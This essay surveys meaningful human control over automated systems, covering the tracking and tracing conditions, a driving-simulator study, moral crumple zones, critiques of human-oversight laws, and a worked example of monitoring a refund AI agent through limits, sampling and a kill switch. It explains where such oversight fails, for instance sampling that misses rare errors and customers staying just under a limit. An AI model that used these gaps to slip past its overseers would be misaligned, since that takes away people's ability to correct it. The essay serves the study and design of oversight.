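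- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking concerns what a system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It answered correctly until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A car that recognised school buses only by their yellow paint might likewise behave correctly for months, then drive past a white one. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so one car can track people's reasons better than another.

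The reasons need not be those of the person using the machine. A car should obey traffic laws even if its owner would like to speed. The reasons also don't have to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty because of that control.

Tracing fails if the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group then meets only half of the condition.

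Neither condition requires a person to act at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an outcome from far away and well in advance, so they disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons who say a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that existing military procedures are enough. Before releasing such a weapon, a commander would have to judge its accuracy, whether civilians might be near, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

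*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) notes that the account doesn't specify whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or knowing how it works inside. It adds that reasons don't always favour one action. If one job applicant has more experience and another has better references, there may be no single right ranking for a hiring system to track. Somebody still has to choose between them, and the tracking condition doesn't determine who.

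### From philosophy to measurement

Researchers have since tried to turn these conditions into something they can test. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a method that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control over it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that a system under such control should have. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, turned three of them into questions for drivers:

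| Property | What drivers rated from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| The system has clear limits, including moral ones, and stays within them | Not rated, because the limits were the same throughout |
| People and machine have compatible pictures of each other and the situation | Whether the car understood them, whether they understood it, and whether they worked together |
| People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome | Whether they had sufficient control |
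| The system's actions link to a person who is aware of being responsible | Whether they felt responsible |

In the experiment, 24 people aged 23 to 36 each wore a virtual reality headset and sat at a steering wheel. Their simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards it. Each person drove once by hand and eight times with automated steering.

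The automated drives used two modes, four times each. In *shared control*, the driver and the automation steered at the same time, and each could push against the other. In *traded control*, only one steered at a time. The driver took over by pushing hard enough on the wheel, and the automation gradually took control back after the driver eased off for a second. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

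Four of the eight measures of behaviour differed clearly between the modes. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary:

| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 longer |
| Strongest force the driver used on the wheel | 0.57 higher |
| Shortest time to a collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 shorter |
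| Number of times the driver took over | 1.37 fewer |

These results favour shared control, but the first and last make the comparison look more certain than it is, because George and colleagues detected reactions and takeovers differently in the two modes. They measured time to collision the same way in both, and the modes differed less on that measure.

Drivers also tended to rate their control higher in the shared mode. But across the automated drives, those who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. One possible explanation is that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, and making a big correction feels like being in control. The result could also be due to chance, because George and colleagues tested 15 links between ratings and behaviour. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be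 about a one in five chance of finding at least one link this strong.

Drivers felt better understood when they and the automation pushed against each other less, which was the only predicted link that proved correct. But the feeling was mistaken, because the car followed a fixed path and didn't adapt to anyone.

Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes and didn't differ significantly. The researchers had told drivers beforehand that they must intervene if the car behaved unsafely. People seem able to accept responsibility because someone assigns it to them, whether or not the machine makes it easy to act.

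The participants were mostly students and academics, and they had no pedals. George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their method, not as general findings about drivers. Even so, the mismatches are a good reason not to judge how much control overseers have by asking how much they feel they have.

### Delegating without losing control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin with what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come true anyway don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. In their account, a person or organisation needs four things to be in control:

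1. They can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
2. They have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which is Ashby's requisite variety.
4. The goals of those who do the work fit well enough with their own.

A person can control an outcome without doing the work themselves. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets its drivers' routes and pays a bonus for meeting a target. The drivers decide how to drive and unload, but the company still controls whether parcels arrive on time.

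Delegation can increase control. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control of a larger goal means giving up control of the details. A manager who dictates every step to a team of experts may get a worse solution than one who states the problem and lets them solve it.

The third requirement explains how someone can have the power to act and still lack control. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if its settings never let it run at full power, the house gets cold. Similarly, a supervisor may have the right to stop a production line but never use it because the firm punishes lost output. Control also depends on how often a person checks. A manager who reads a weekly report can correct a slow decline in quality, but can't stop a fault that does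 its damage in ten minutes.

This definition is broader than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, and in one respect weaker. A firm might reliably reach its goals with AI agents that none of its staff properly understand. Chin and colleagues could count that firm as in control as long as it kept getting results, but the firm would fail the tracing condition. The difference matters when a customer is injured and wants to know who should have prevented it.

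### Taking the blame without having control

Organisations sometimes have the opposite problem, in which one person is clearly responsible but could do little. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

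Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room that misled the operators, and managers had ignored repeated clogs in the filter whose blockage started the accident. A presidential commission described these wider failures, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

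Elish sees the same danger in self-driving cars. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. This case is less clear than Three Mile Island, because federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, so the driver may have received too much of the blame even if she deserved some.

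Kozlovski uses the same crash to explain why the tracing condition requires more than a named responsible person. That person must also be suitably trained, and the system must make it technically possible for them to act.

### When a veto exists only on paper

When automated decisions raise worries, governments often respond by requiring a human to review the decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition.

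Green writes that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and a junior employee to blame for the errors.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify the decision in writing and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only after approval. NuScale did something similar when it tested three-person crews before the nuclear regulator approved them. Those crews did well, so Green's finding doesn't apply to every kind of supervision, though the reactors' design also left them few urgent actions to take.

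Some oversight fails because people lose attention or skill, but even an alert expert needs time to decide. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that, for weapons, merely requiring an operator somewhere in the sequence of an attack is too loose a standard, because the operator may have only seconds to decide, using limited information that the machine has selected.

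To veto a machine's actions effectively, a person needs enough time to check each action before it takes effect, and enough hours to check them all. Suppose the refund agent announces each payment ten seconds before making it, and the clerk needs three minutes to check one. The clerk can't finish checking a payment before the agent makes it, even if there is only one a day. If the shop delays each payment by a day, the clerk can stop the bad ones they find, but checking all 900 payments a week would take 45 hours.

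Computer programs have for years traded shares too fast for people to approve each trade, but people can still decide beforehand when trading must stop. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when programs trading at a speed and scale that people couldn't manage helped to send prices into a sudden plunge. Regulators responded with new rules, including automatic pauses when a share's price moves too far too quickly.

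### Controlling a machine in advance

Those trading pauses address both Green's criticism and the problem of speed. Green's criticism is about human judgement at the moment of each decision, but people can also exercise control beforehand, when they have time to think, through limits, permissions and design.

Calvert describes three policies for autonomous weapons, proposed by Amoroso and Tamburrini, that suit other machines too:

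- *Boxed autonomy*: people confine the machine to set conditions, and it acts freely within them.
- *Denied autonomy*: a person controls every critical event.
- *Supervised autonomy*: people watch the whole time and step in when necessary.

Boxed autonomy, such as the $100 refund limit, takes the least human effort while the machine is running. Amoroso and Tamburrini would choose between such policies with "if-then" rules, which set how much human involvement a machine needs based on its task, where it operates and how it works. The refund shop already has a simple rule of this kind, which bars its agent from handling injury claims.

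People can also keep control by changing a machine's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it drove only in lanes separated from them. The city would have to build those lanes, but nobody would need to watch the car in case it met a cyclist.

Limits work only for problems that somebody foresaw, and they can become outdated. Dishonest customers might learn to claim $99 to stay under a $100 limit. People therefore also need a way to notice when a limit stops working, and checking a random sample of decisions often takes the least effort.

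Suppose the refund agent normally gets 2 per cent of approvals wrong. The clerk checks 50 a week, recognises every error among them and raises the alarm if there are four or more. The clerk would then raise a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate jumped to 10 per cent, the clerk would have a 75 per cent chance of raising the alarm in the first week and a 94 per cent chance of doing so within two. Meanwhile, the agent would make about 90 wrong payments a week, but the $100 limit would keep the weekly loss below about $9,000.

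If the head of customer service spends half an hour a week on the results, this control takes three hours, or 12 seconds per approval. That doesn't include the clerk's work on the 100 requests that the agent passes on.

Sampling is nearly useless against rare disasters. An error that affects one approval in 10,000 would happen about every 11 weeks, but the clerk would see one only about every four years. If such an error could ruin the shop, the shop would need either a limit that makes the error impossible or a check on every case.

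The remaining safeguard is the power to stop the machine. This works only if the machine can stop safely. A refund can be delayed, and Waymo could park its cars during the San Francisco power cut, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The person with the power to stop the machine must also know when to use it. The operators at Three Mile Island shut off the emergency pumps, and the reactor would have been safer if they had left them running.

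### Testing a named overseer

An organisation that names someone as the overseer of a machine can ask five questions about them:

| Does the overseer have... | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information? | They can see the facts behind a decision, not just the machine's conclusion | The screen shows only "approve" and "reject" |
| Time? | They can reach a judgement before the action takes effect, at the usual volume of work | Decisions arrive faster than anyone could read them |
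| Skill? | They recognise errors that somebody has planted, and have practised recently | Nobody has tested them since their training |
| Authority? | Their decision takes effect without a manager's permission and without a penalty for delay | They have never overruled the machine |
| An available alternative? | Something safe happens if they refuse or switch the machine off | Nobody else could do the work |

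A warning sign is a reason to investigate, not proof. An overseer may never have overruled a machine because it has never been wrong.

The overseer needs all five at once. If each is independently present in 90 per cent of cases, all five are present together in only 59 per cent. More authority can't make up for missing information, as Three Mile Island showed.

The answers also depend on what the person is supposed to control. The refund clerk has no control over most individual payments, because the agent makes them before anyone reviews them. The clerk has much more control over the agent as a whole, because the clerk learns about its work from the weekly sample, has time to do the checks, and is allowed to switch it off and pass requests to three trained colleagues. The shop could fairly hold the clerk responsible for failing to report a rise in errors, but not for a wrong payment that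 the clerk never saw.
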